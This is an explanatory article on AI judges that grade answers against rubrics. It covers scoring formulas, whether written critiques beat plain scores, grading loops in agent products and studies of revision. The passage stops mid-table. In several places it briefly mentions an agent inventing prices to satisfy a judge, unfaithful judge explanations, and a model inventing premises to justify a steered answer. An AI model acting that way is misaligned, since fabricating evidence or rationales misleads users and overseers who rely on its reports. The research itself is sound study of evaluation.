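# Asking an AI judge what would raise the score: written critiques, plain scores and whether the feedback improves answers

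## What the judge is asked for and how the prompt is written

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. A judge is a language model that takes a question, an answer and a standard of quality and returns a verdict. Papers also call it an evaluator, grader or autograder, and they often call the model whose answers it grades the policy or the solver, though "answering model" is plainer. The same model can both answer and judge, and the answer can also come from a person, as when a judge marks a pupil's essay.

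Researchers began using AI judges because open-ended answers are hard to grade in any other way. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but an explanation or an essay has no single correct wording. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they misjudge good answers that are worded differently. Expert readers grade better, but they are slow and must be paid. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared the cost of a judge with that of non-expert graders. Three administrative assistants each took about five hours to grade 47 school essays, at a cost of $300 per person. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for about 19 cents, and its scores were closer to those of experts. The comparison used only three human graders and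 left out the cost of the expert scores needed to check a judge's accuracy. The report also lists faults of AI judges, including a preference for their own output and a bias related to length.

The standard of quality is usually a rubric, an idea from education. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a description of each score level and a weight for each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement. An analytic rubric has a separate score for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric is a list of statements that are either true or false of the answer, so the judge decides whether the answer does something, not how well it does it. According to the survey, the field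 moved toward the finer kinds partly because developers could learn little from a single overall score about why a model had failed.

Atomic rubrics can grow very large. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with search results, against 41,180 criteria for medical answers. Each criterion took a separate request. About 70 per cent of the criteria described content a good answer should include, and the rest described content to avoid.

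### From criteria to a score

Take an invented case. A homeowner asks whether to repair or replace a twelve-year-old gas boiler, and a model writes back recommending a new one. The rubric has four criteria, each with levels from 1 to 5, and the judge settles on these:

| Criterion | Weight | Level | Points (weight × level ÷ 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the facts about boilers are right | 25 | 3 | 15 |
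| Support: figures or examples back the claims | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Fit: the advice suits this homeowner | 30 | 3 | 18 |
| Clarity: a lay reader can follow it | 25 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 56 |

The boiler is made up, but the weights and levels are those with which Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, illustrate the scoring rule of their writing tool. If *w* is a criterion's weight, *s* the level the judge chose and *L* the number of levels, then

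overall score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄) / L = (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) / 5 = 56.

If the support score for the homeowner's answer rises from 2 to 4 and the other scores stay the same, the second term becomes 80 and the total becomes 64.

Under this formula, raising a criterion by one level adds its weight divided by five, so a level on support adds 4 points and a level on fit adds 6. Support is the weakest part of the answer, but two more levels there would add only 8 points, while two more on fit would add 12 and bring the total to 68. A judge without the weights can identify the weakest part of an answer but not the change that would add most to the score.

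With true-or-false criteria the sum is simpler. In the usual version, set out in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the weights add up to one and the score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer satisfies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also allow negative weights for faults. They divide the total weight of all the criteria that the judge marks true by the sum of the positive weights alone. Suppose the boiler rubric had four true-or-false criteria with the same weights, plus a fifth, "tells the homeowner to open the boiler casing", with a weight of −20. An answer that met all four and committed the fault would get (100 − 20)/100, or 0.8.

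True-or-false grading loses detail. If "true" means full satisfaction (level 5), the boiler answer gets zero both before and after the improvement in support. This can matter because developers use these scores to rank candidate answers, to pick training examples, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

### The parts of the prompt

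A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to the model. Dev and colleagues describe the simplest kind of rubric prompt, which asks for the whole evaluation in one request. It starts with an instruction and a description of every possible score, which stay the same throughout a test. Next come the question and the answer, which change each time. The last part specifies the format of the judge's reply.

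Descriptions of score levels vary in how clearly they show what would raise the score. In the six-level essay scale that Dev and colleagues used, a typical level 4 essay has "adequate examples, reasons, and other evidence", while an essay may score 3 because its examples are "inadequate". A judge can sort essays with these words, but a writer at level 3 learns from them only that the examples should be adequate. An atomic criterion such as "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious" states exactly what a failing answer should add.

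That criterion comes from the grading prompt of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues use it as the default in their experiments. The judge receives the conversation and a single criterion. Most of the rest of the prompt explains how to read criteria. When a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them. When a criterion gives a list after "such as" or "including", the answer need not cover every item. When a criterion describes a fault, "true" means that the fault is present, so a concise answer gets "false" on "Is overly verbose", which is the good result. The judge must reply in JSON, a format of named fields that software can read, with the fields "explanation" and "criteria_met".

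The judge still has to decide how much evidence is enough. To test how much the verdicts depended on this, Zhang and colleagues wrote two optional instructions. The strict one tells the judge to count a condition as met only when it is "directly observable in the response", while the lenient one also accepts reasonable support from the response as a whole. If the boiler answer said that the new model "pays for itself", the two instructions could lead to opposite verdicts on whether it discusses cost.

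Another choice is whether to send the judge one criterion per request or all of them together. Separate requests cost more, but in a single request the judge's decision on a criterion can depend on the criterion's position in the list.

### Score, justification and suggested changes

Prompts that look much alike can ask for three different things. A plain score is a number or a pass/fail verdict with no explanation. A justification is text that explains why the answer received its score. Suggested changes are text about what would have to be different for the answer to score higher. "Critique" is the loose word for the judge's written assessment, whichever of the last two it contains. For the boiler answer, a judge might return the following on the second criterion:

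| Request | Possible reply on support |
|---|---|
| Plain score | 2 out of 5 |
| Justification | The answer promises lower gas bills but gives no figure for the saving or for the price of a new boiler. |
| Suggested changes | To reach level 4, give a price range for a new boiler and an estimate of the yearly saving, and work out how many years it takes to recover the cost. |

Here the justification also suggests the remedy because the fault is an omission, but it wouldn't if the fault were an error. "The stated efficiency of old boilers is wrong" is a good justification for a 3 on accuracy, but it doesn't give the right figure to a model that lacks it.

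Requests for a plain score can be blunt. One prompt in the RAND report, produced by the optimisation software DSPy, ends with the instruction "Respond only with Score: X". The software also changed the scale from the essays' official six levels to four. Requests for a justification tend to be more elaborate. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) prints an essay-scoring prompt with three output fields in a fixed order: the evidence in the essay, the reasoning from that evidence to a score point, and the score, from 0 to 4. For an essay near a boundary, the judge must "state why the adjacent point fits less well". This explanation comes close to a suggestion for improvement only when the adjacent point is the higher one, since otherwise it just defends the score.

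Other prompts ask for "feedback" without explaining what that means. Dev and colleagues reproduce the prompt needed for Prometheus, a family of open models trained specifically for grading. It gives the judge a reference answer that deserves the top score, then asks for "a detailed feedback" followed by a number. A few lines later, the same prompt limits the feedback to one sentence, and it doesn't require the judge to mention any change.

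Bai and colleagues separate the requests more carefully than most. In their tool, the judge explains why it chose a level ("why") and why it did not choose each of the others ("why not"). The user can also pick a target level and ask "how to" reach it. A separate prompt then gives the model the writing, the current score, the target score and the earlier "why not" text, with an instruction to make "the fewest changes possible". The model returns an edited version with a reason for each changed sentence, and the user accepts or rejects the edits one at a time. The target matters because the boiler answer might reach level 3 on support with one price but might need a full comparison of repair and replacement costs to reach level 5.

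Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest set of variants, because they changed the output of a single grading prompt and left most of the rest alone:

| Variant | Output fields, in the order printed | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|
| Critique-first (the default) | explanation, criteria_met | Explain why the answer meets the criterion or not, then give true or false |
| Score-first | criteria_met, explanation | "Generate the binary verdict before the explanation" |
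| Verdict-only | criteria_met, explanation | Give true or false and leave the explanation empty |
| 0–10 rating | criteria_score, explanation | Give partial credit and explain any score below 10 |

The rating prompt comes closest to requiring suggested changes. Whenever the score is below 10, the judge must "identify the important missing or partially satisfied requirements". For example, the judge might give the boiler answer a 3 on the support criterion and write "no price, no estimate of savings". This feedback falls between the two kinds of critique. It explains why the answer lost points, and a reader can turn it into a list of things to do, but the judge does not have to say how to do them.

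The order of the fields matters because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. The explanation can shape the score only if it comes first. This distinction is less clear for a model that reasons privately before it replies, since some kind of critique then precedes the score in every format. The rating template, as printed, puts the score before the explanation, while the default true-or-false prompt puts the explanation first. A comparison between the two therefore changes the order as well as the scale, and either could contribute to a difference in results.

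Zhang and colleagues wrote one more prompt for their revision experiments, which asks only for suggested changes and not for a score. The judge is to write "concise, concrete feedback that would help another model correct the answer", without mentioning scores or criteria.

### Grading loops in agent tools

Several commercial agent products now include a loop that uses critiques of this sort. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as web search or a file editor. The agent produces a draft, a judge checks it against a rubric, and the software sends the judge's remarks on unmet criteria back to the agent, which tries again. The loop ends when the judge passes the draft or the agent runs out of attempts.

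Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a documentation page for its Managed Agents service, gives the limit as three rounds by default and twenty at most. The judge works in a separate context window, so it does not see the reasoning that led the agent to its draft. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* describes a similar feature, still in beta, with the same default of three rounds. Its judge gives each failed criterion a field named "gap", which holds "actionable feedback". Developers can give that judge tools to run tests or read files; without them, it sees only the transcript of the agent's work.

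In Mastra's *Rubric scorer*, the judge gives a verdict and a reason for every criterion, but the overall score is 1 if the draft meets all the required criteria and 0 otherwise. Strands Agents' *strands.vended_plugins.goal.plugin* returns the feedback as though the user had written it, and adds a time limit. Anthropic also has a lighter version in its programming tool Claude Code, where a small, fast model reads the conversation after each turn and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason.

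When an answer must meet every criterion to pass, the score doesn't show partial progress, so the agent has to rely on the written critique. If the homeowner's rubric required level 4 on every criterion, for example, Mastra's score would be 0 both before and after the rise from 56 to 64. The agent would have to read the written reasons to learn that support was now good enough and that three criteria remained to be met.

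*Outcomes*, an Anthropic tutorial (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), includes the record of one such loop. An agent wrote a short brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, and the judge rejected it twice. The first draft described the effect of demand charges, which are fees for peak power use, but gave no figure. It also cited a news article for a charging company's net loss, although the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly report. The agent added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and found a document on the regulator's website, but the judge noticed that it was a press release filed as an exhibit. On the third pass the agent had the right filing, and the loop ended after about thirteen minutes.

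The rubric in that tutorial required the judge to say "what's wrong and what to do" only for faulty citations. For gaps in coverage, the judge just had to name the requirement the brief had failed. Both rejections were for gaps in coverage, so the agent revised its brief using justifications without suggested fixes. These were enough because the criteria were so specific. Most of Nowicki and Bhat's advice is about making criteria specific. They warn that the usual failure is "a grader that approves everything", and they recommend a rubric that requires the judge to produce evidence, such as a page it has opened, before it can pass a criterion.

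Documentation and a single successful run show that people use these loops, but not that the critiques help. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the feature raised task success by up to 10 points over "a standard prompting loop" in the company's own tests. That figure is the best case, and the announcement omits the tasks, the number of runs and a description of the standard loop. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the judge's critiques from that of a clear rubric or extra attempts.

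### Three questions to keep apart

The judge that writes the feedback also decides whether the loop has succeeded. An agent might repair the boiler answer by inventing a price and a saving. If the judge takes the figures at face value, support rises to 4 and the total to 64. If the judge spots the invention and lowers accuracy by one level, the total is 59. The homeowner is worse off either way. Researchers therefore have to check more than whether the score rose to find out if critiques are worth asking for, and their studies fall into groups by which of three questions they address.

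To test whether a judge scores more accurately when it also writes a critique, researchers hold the answers fixed, vary the prompt, and compare the judge's scores with scores they trust more, from experts or stronger models. No one revises the answers, so the test doesn't show whether the critique is useful as advice, even if it makes the scores more accurate.

Checking whether advice improves an answer requires a revised version of that answer and a grader other than the one that gave the advice. It also requires comparing the revision with what the model writes on a second try without advice.

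Another question is whether critiques improve later answers. The critiques are used beforehand, either to train the answering model or to change its instructions, and the model is then tested on new questions without feedback. Zhang and colleagues examined all three matters in one project and found that more accurate judgements did not always produce a better model after training, so each has to be tested separately.

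## Why suggested changes might help more than a score, and why they might not

The usual argument for asking a judge to write more than a number is that a number holds very little. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, put figures on this. They count in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, so it carries at most

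log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, each one carries at most log₂(150,000) ≈ 17.2 bits, and a critique of 1,024 tokens carries at most

1,024 × 17.2 ≈ 17,600 bits,

which is over 5,000 times as much as the score.

The larger figure counts every possible string of 1,024 tokens, and nearly all of those are gibberish. Ye and colleagues note in a footnote that the figure is a maximum capacity, not a measure of how much useful guidance the text contains. In one of their training comparisons, a bare rubric did about as well as a full critique of the answer.

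What the feedback tells the writer matters more than how many bits it contains. Telling the writer of the boiler answer which of the four criteria to work on takes only log₂(4) = 2 bits, fewer than a score from 1 to 10. Giving the levels for all four criteria takes 4 × log₂(5) ≈ 9.3 bits and, with the weights, would show which improvement would raise the score most, without a written critique. The total alone wouldn't show this, because 17 different sets of levels add up to 56. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for text on similar grounds in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They say a pass/fail reward gives one bit per attempt, while text can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix. They also warn that a model in training may learn to ignore the text.

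If the same model writes the answer and the critique, the critique can draw only on information the model already has. A second pass may catch a mistake, but it cannot supply a missing fact, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026). They also say that the field has no formal results on when written feedback helps.

*Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer feedback is better when the main content stays the same. Seven models translated sentences from parliamentary records, and judges scored and criticised the translations. Another model then rewrote each criticism in a short and a long version, keeping the same score, main issue and recommendation. The short version, less than half the length of the original comment, led to better revisions than the long one in all 42 combinations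 of model and translation direction. On xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, revisions averaged 83.30 with short feedback and 80.67 with long feedback. The unrevised translations averaged 83.46, so even the short feedback did not help on average. The models were fairly small, and xCOMET is a trained model that can err, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more information in the feedback means better revisions.

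### Which comes first

A critique might also improve the score itself, provided the judge writes it first. If x is the prompt, c the critique and s the score, the two orders are

critique-first: P(c, s | x) = P(c | x) × P(s | x, c)

score-first: P(s, c | x) = P(s | x) × P(c | x, s).

When the judge gives the score first, the score's probability, P(s | x), does not depend on the critique c, so the judge may write the critique only to justify that score.

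There is evidence that earlier text steers what follows. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a hint in models' private reasoning, and the answers changed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that write their reasoning before a verdict, and concluded that the verdict only records a decision already made in the written reasoning. But the decision can come even earlier. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations toward a wrong answer, the model changed its answer and sometimes invented premises to support it. A critique may therefore appear before the score without having determined it.

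If the critique does influence the score, a bad critique can do harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes judges whose reasoning led them to reject correct answers, often after deriving a slightly wrong rule. Critics reviewing computer programs traced correct code wrongly and based objections on the mistake.

Whether writing a critique first makes a judge more accurate depends on how often the critique is sound. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a judge is right 80 per cent of the time without a critique, 95 per cent of the time after writing a sound one and 30 per cent of the time after writing a faulty one. If 90 per cent of its critiques are sound, its accuracy rises to 88.5 per cent. If only 70 per cent are sound, its accuracy falls to 75.5 per cent. In this example, critiques improve accuracy only when more than about 77 per cent of them are sound.

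Reported results are mixed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges did worse on easy comparisons when they gave no explanation before the verdict, but on hard comparisons a few of the strongest did as well or slightly better without one. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that a judge agreed more with human annotators when it gave its score first.

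### When the explanation is not the reason

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the score. An unfaithful explanation can still convince a reader. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested faithfulness mainly with pairs of summaries that were paraphrases of each other. They labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program, then told the judge that the labels were the wrong way round. With an ordinary prompt, five small judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. The texts had not changed, so the labels strongly influenced the verdicts, whatever merits the explanations cited. When the verdict stayed the same despite the change of labels, the explanations still changed a good deal.

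Tapwal and colleagues then had the judges write notes with quoted evidence and score from those notes alone, without being able to change them. Reversals dropped to between 5 and 22 per cent. Part of the drop may come from ties, which the judges declared far more often this way, though a tie is a sensible verdict on two paraphrases. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

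Even a correct verdict can come with a poor explanation. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists three faults: the explanation cites false evidence, overlooks something important, or doesn't support the verdict that follows it.

Faithfulness may not matter much, though, to someone who wants a better answer. If the judge marked down the boiler answer because it was short but wrote that it lacked a price, the explanation is unfaithful, but the homeowner still needs a price. Unlike a justification, a suggested change can also be tested directly, by making it and checking whether the new score is higher.

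The check needs a fresh conversation because the earlier verdict can bias the new one, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the earlier exchange in view had a large effect. In one of its examples, a model was asked to change an arithmetic problem so that the answer became 25, but the correct answer to the changed problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how small the edit is, which matters because a complete rewrite could raise the score without showing what had been wrong. Training may help models predict the effects of edits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on the tested effects of edits, and they got better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers.

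A faithful explanation can still be useless as advice. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of why fixed rules had denied requests, such as applications for public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a denial. The model mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but a family that acted on it would be denied again because of the home. An all-or-nothing rubric such as Mastra's has the same problem.

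Arunkumar V asked three small models to tell a person whose request had been denied exactly what to change, but following the advice as written got the request approved in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases. Asking the models to name every rule behind the denial worked much better. The strongest models did not need that instruction. In 92 to 99 per cent of denials with several possible reasons, they cited enough facts that some change to those facts would reverse the decision.

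Judges can catch this kind of bad advice if the prompt asks about it. When Arunkumar V asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna whether an explanation's reasons were true, its ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones (0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, Luna scored 0.97. A weaker judge scored only 0.67 on that question.

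### The expected gain from one revision

These arguments fit into a simple model. A critique helps if it names a real fault and the answering model then fixes it. It does damage if it contains a false criticism and the model acts on that. So

expected gain = (chance of naming the fault × chance of fixing it × value of the fix) − (chance of a false criticism × chance of acting on it × points lost).

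In the boiler answer, raising support from level 2 to level 4 adds 8 points, and a false correction that lowers accuracy by one level subtracts 5. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Good judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the real fault | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of fixing it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value of the fix | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of a false criticism | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of acting on it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
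| Points lost | 5 | 5 |
| Expected gain | 4.48 − 0.50 = +3.98 | 1.20 − 2.40 = −1.20 |

*CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that every answering model improved with critiques from the judge it introduces, but critiques from a weaker judge often made answers worse.

The quality of the first answer matters as well. If it has no faults, only the damage is left. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the formula for answers that are simply right or wrong. (This is Tianzhu Zhang of Nokia Bell Labs, not the Zhang of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*.) If A is the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

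change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split revised accuracy into much the same two parts. Zhang applied the formula to models that revised their own answers without outside feedback:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (A) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired (R) | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
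| Right answers spoiled (H) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its errors and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had so few errors to correct.

The break-even accuracy, where the change is zero, is R / (R + H), or 86.5 per cent for the larger model. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives that accuracy approaches this same level over many rounds if the two rates stay constant. Under that assumption, the accuracy of a model that starts above the level would fall toward it over twenty rounds.

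A plain score is enough for a judge to prevent some of this damage, by leaving good answers alone. Zhang tested software that decided whether to revise each answer, mostly from signs of confidence in the first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. Zhang treats the result as exploratory, but it suggests that some of the benefit of a grading loop could come from judging which answers need revision rather than from advice on how to revise them.

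### What to compare a critique with

A loop that returns a critique also gives the model another attempt, a view of its old draft and a verdict. An experiment has to separate these:

| Condition | What the model receives | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing, and the first answer stands | The starting level |
| Generic "try again" | Its draft and a request to improve it | The effect of reconsidering |
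| Plain score | Its draft and the score | The added effect of the verdict |
| Full critique | Its draft, the score and the critique | The added effect of the advice |
| Resampling | The question alone, at the same computing cost | What the same budget buys without feedback |

Liu and colleagues' translation study shows why "try again" belongs on the list. One round of revision with the judges' original comments lowered the average score from 83.46 to 82.13. A second pass without feedback raised it slightly, so revision alone did not cause the drop.

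Resampling is a tough comparison because the judge can choose among several drafts, even though one fresh draft is on average no better than the first. If each draft has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The critiques may therefore have contributed nothing when a three-round loop raises success from 30 to 60 per cent. A fair test would compare the loop with the same judge picking the best of the fresh drafts.

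İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran most of these comparisons with three very small programming models. Each of the 290 cases was a task that one model had already failed eight times, and every condition gave the model four more attempts. The models solved 8 cases when shown their failed program and 26 when also given facts from the failed tests. They also solved 26 by resampling, which meant trying again without seeing the old program. The facts seem to have offset the harm of showing the old program without improving on a fresh start. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar harm in small agents, which tended to repeat a tool call they had just seen fail.

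İşcan also used a placebo of generic advice with the same layout and number of bullet points as the real facts. The placebo solved 11 cases, which suggests that the content of the facts mattered, although the difference reversed in a small extra sample. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) made its placebo by shuffling real feedback so that it no longer matched the attempts it described. The equivalent for a written critique would be a critique of a different answer.

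All the conditions also need the same grader, because the choice of grader can change the result. *RAudit* (2026) had GPT-4o and the more capable GPT-5.2 grade the same answers from five models, before and after criticism. With GPT-4o as the grader, criticism fixed more answers than it broke for four of the five models. Switching to GPT-5.2 changed how three of the five were classified by their response to criticism.

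## Experiments on scoring: whether writing a critique makes the score more accurate

In 2023, researchers often told an AI judge to write only a score. G-Eval, a much-discussed method from that year, ended its prompts with "score only". *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) tested how this restriction affected the scores. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, scored news summaries and conversational replies that people had already rated. The task description and criteria stayed the same, and only the final request varied. One version asked for only the score. A "free text" version asked how good the text was on a numbered scale and left the form of the reply open. The other two required an explanation, either before or after the score. The model answered each request 20 times, and Chiang and Lee averaged the scores.

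The table gives the correlation between those averages and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Quality rated | Score only | Free text | Score, then explanation | Analysis, then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
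| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Replies: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Replies: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

The fourth column is puzzling because the explanation comes after the score and so cannot have influenced it. Yet on the coherence of summaries, the correlation rose from 0.344 to 0.557. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to human ratings are easier to explain. They did not test this conjecture.

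The free-text results suggest that part of the gain came simply from removing the words "score only", which seem to have lowered accuracy by themselves. Most replies to the free-text prompt contained only a number, but they matched the human ratings better than the score-only replies did on seven of the eight qualities, and better than scores followed by an explanation on four. For the coherence of summaries, free text accounts for 0.116 of the 0.213 rise, so more than half of the improvement came without any explanation. The words "score only" may have made the model repeat the same number, which would leave little variation to average over 20 replies. That would fit the paper's finding that G-Eval's prompt did much worse when the researchers made the model's sampling less random, while the prompts that asked for explanations performed about the same.

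Analysing before rating gave the higher correlation on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. Their guideline, "Always ask ChatGPT to explain/analyze when rating", applied to either order and was based on one model and two kinds of text.

### When the critique is advice to the writer

Chiang and Lee asked for reasons, but the prompts Stahl, Biermann and colleagues (2024) used in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* come much closer to asking for suggested changes. Their judge was Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the texts came from a collection of 12,980 essays by American pupils, each marked by two people. Some prompts asked for feedback that would help the pupil "to achieve better grades in the future", and others asked the judge to explain the score. The researchers tried several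 wordings and personas, such as a teacher's assistant, and for each type of request they kept the combination that had worked best on a separate set of essays.

They measured agreement with the human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a mark two points off counts four times as much as a mark one point off.

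| What the judge writes, in order | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|
| Score only | 0.529 |
| Score, then feedback | 0.517 |
| Score, then feedback, with "Let's think step by step" | 0.519 |
| Feedback, then score | 0.527 |
| Analysis by the rubric, then feedback, then score | 0.533 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.513 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.533 |

The text of the paper gives 0.553 for the two best prompts, but their results on the eight groups of essays average 0.533. The gain over a plain score is therefore 0.004, too small to mean much. Even that gain may come from the rubric, which is included in the instructions that ask for feedback or an explanation. The score-only instruction that Stahl and colleagues print gives the judge only the range of marks. Even with the rubric, all three score-first prompts did worse than the plain score, the reverse of what Chiang and Lee found.

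Among the prompts that asked for text, those that put the text before the score had agreement 0.010 to 0.020 higher. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between essay tasks. The prompt with analysis and feedback raised agreement from 0.448 to 0.546 on the first task but lowered it from 0.479 to 0.424 on the third. Showing the judge one marked essay raised agreement for the score-then-feedback prompt from 0.517 to 0.540, a larger gain than any reordering produced. An older system trained on these essays reached 0.794.

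Stahl and colleagues also tested whether scoring affects feedback. Twelve people rated 24 pieces of feedback on a seven-point scale, and feedback written without a score was rated highest on all five questions. On whether it suited pupils of that age, it averaged 5.75, against 5.21 for feedback followed by a score. The researchers concluded that scoring had little effect on the quality of feedback. When Mistral rated the texts, feedback combined with a score averaged between 7.3 and 8.5 out of 10, depending on the prompt, and explanations of the score averaged 7.2 to 7.3. This suggests that asking a model to justify a score tends to produce less useful advice than asking it to help the pupil. But Mistral was rating its own writing, its ratings correlated only moderately with those of the twelve people (0.61), and no pupils revised their essays in the study.

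Detailed rubrics may explain why the early gains did not carry over. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B and found that reasoning before scoring helped less when the judge already had detailed criteria. Reference answers and descriptions of the score levels mattered more.

*LISAA* (Cohen, Agmon and colleagues, 2024) reports a small result in the other direction. AI judges rated from 1 to 3 how well chatbots handled questions with a hidden security risk, such as how to silence reminders to change a password. The judges agreed with one another slightly less when they explained first (0.916, where 1 is perfect) than when they gave only a score (0.925). Agreement among judges doesn't establish accuracy, because they can share a mistake. The scores of the three judges finally chosen correlated highly with human scores (0.87 to 0.91), but the paper doesn't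 report the same check for the prompt with explanations.

### Judges trained to write a critique first

Developers can train a judge to make better use of a critique, rather than only prompting it to write one. Most of this work concerns reward models, which score answers to guide the training of another model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes models that return only a number, models that return a written critique, and "semi-scalar" models that return both. The first kind produces its number in a single step, without first working anything out in writing.

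Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built a model of the semi-scalar kind in three steps. They first trained a Llama-3 model to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, which described an answer's weaknesses and ways to improve it. The trained model then wrote its own critiques of all the answers in the training data. Finally, the researchers trained it to give a score after reading the question, the answer and its own critique. For each pair of answers, this last step minimises

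loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)),

where x is the question, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and the worse answer, c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques, r is the score, and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. With equal scores the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better, these models picked the right answer more often than ordinary reward models did, by 4.65 percentage points for the smaller version and 5.84 for the larger. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the scores to pick the best of 16 answers. The chosen answers' win rate against a stronger model's answers rose by only 1.84 points for the smaller version and 0.89 for the larger.

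The second step was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scorer on the large model's critiques instead of its own, the win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than the whole gain. A scorer trained only on good critiques does badly with the weaker ones it writes itself. The comparison with ordinary reward models also doesn't isolate the effect of writing before scoring. The large model supplied the labels for both kinds, but only the critique-writing kind was also trained on the large model's critiques, so some of the gain may come from that extra training.

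Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, gave the writing to a separate model. (This is Zihuiwen Ye of Oxford, not the Ye of *LLM-as-a-Coach*.) The reward model read each answer together with another model's critique of it, and learned from 5,000 human comparisons. The results depended on both the critic and the starting model:

| Starting model | Critic | Reasoning and code | Trick questions |
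|---|---|---|---|
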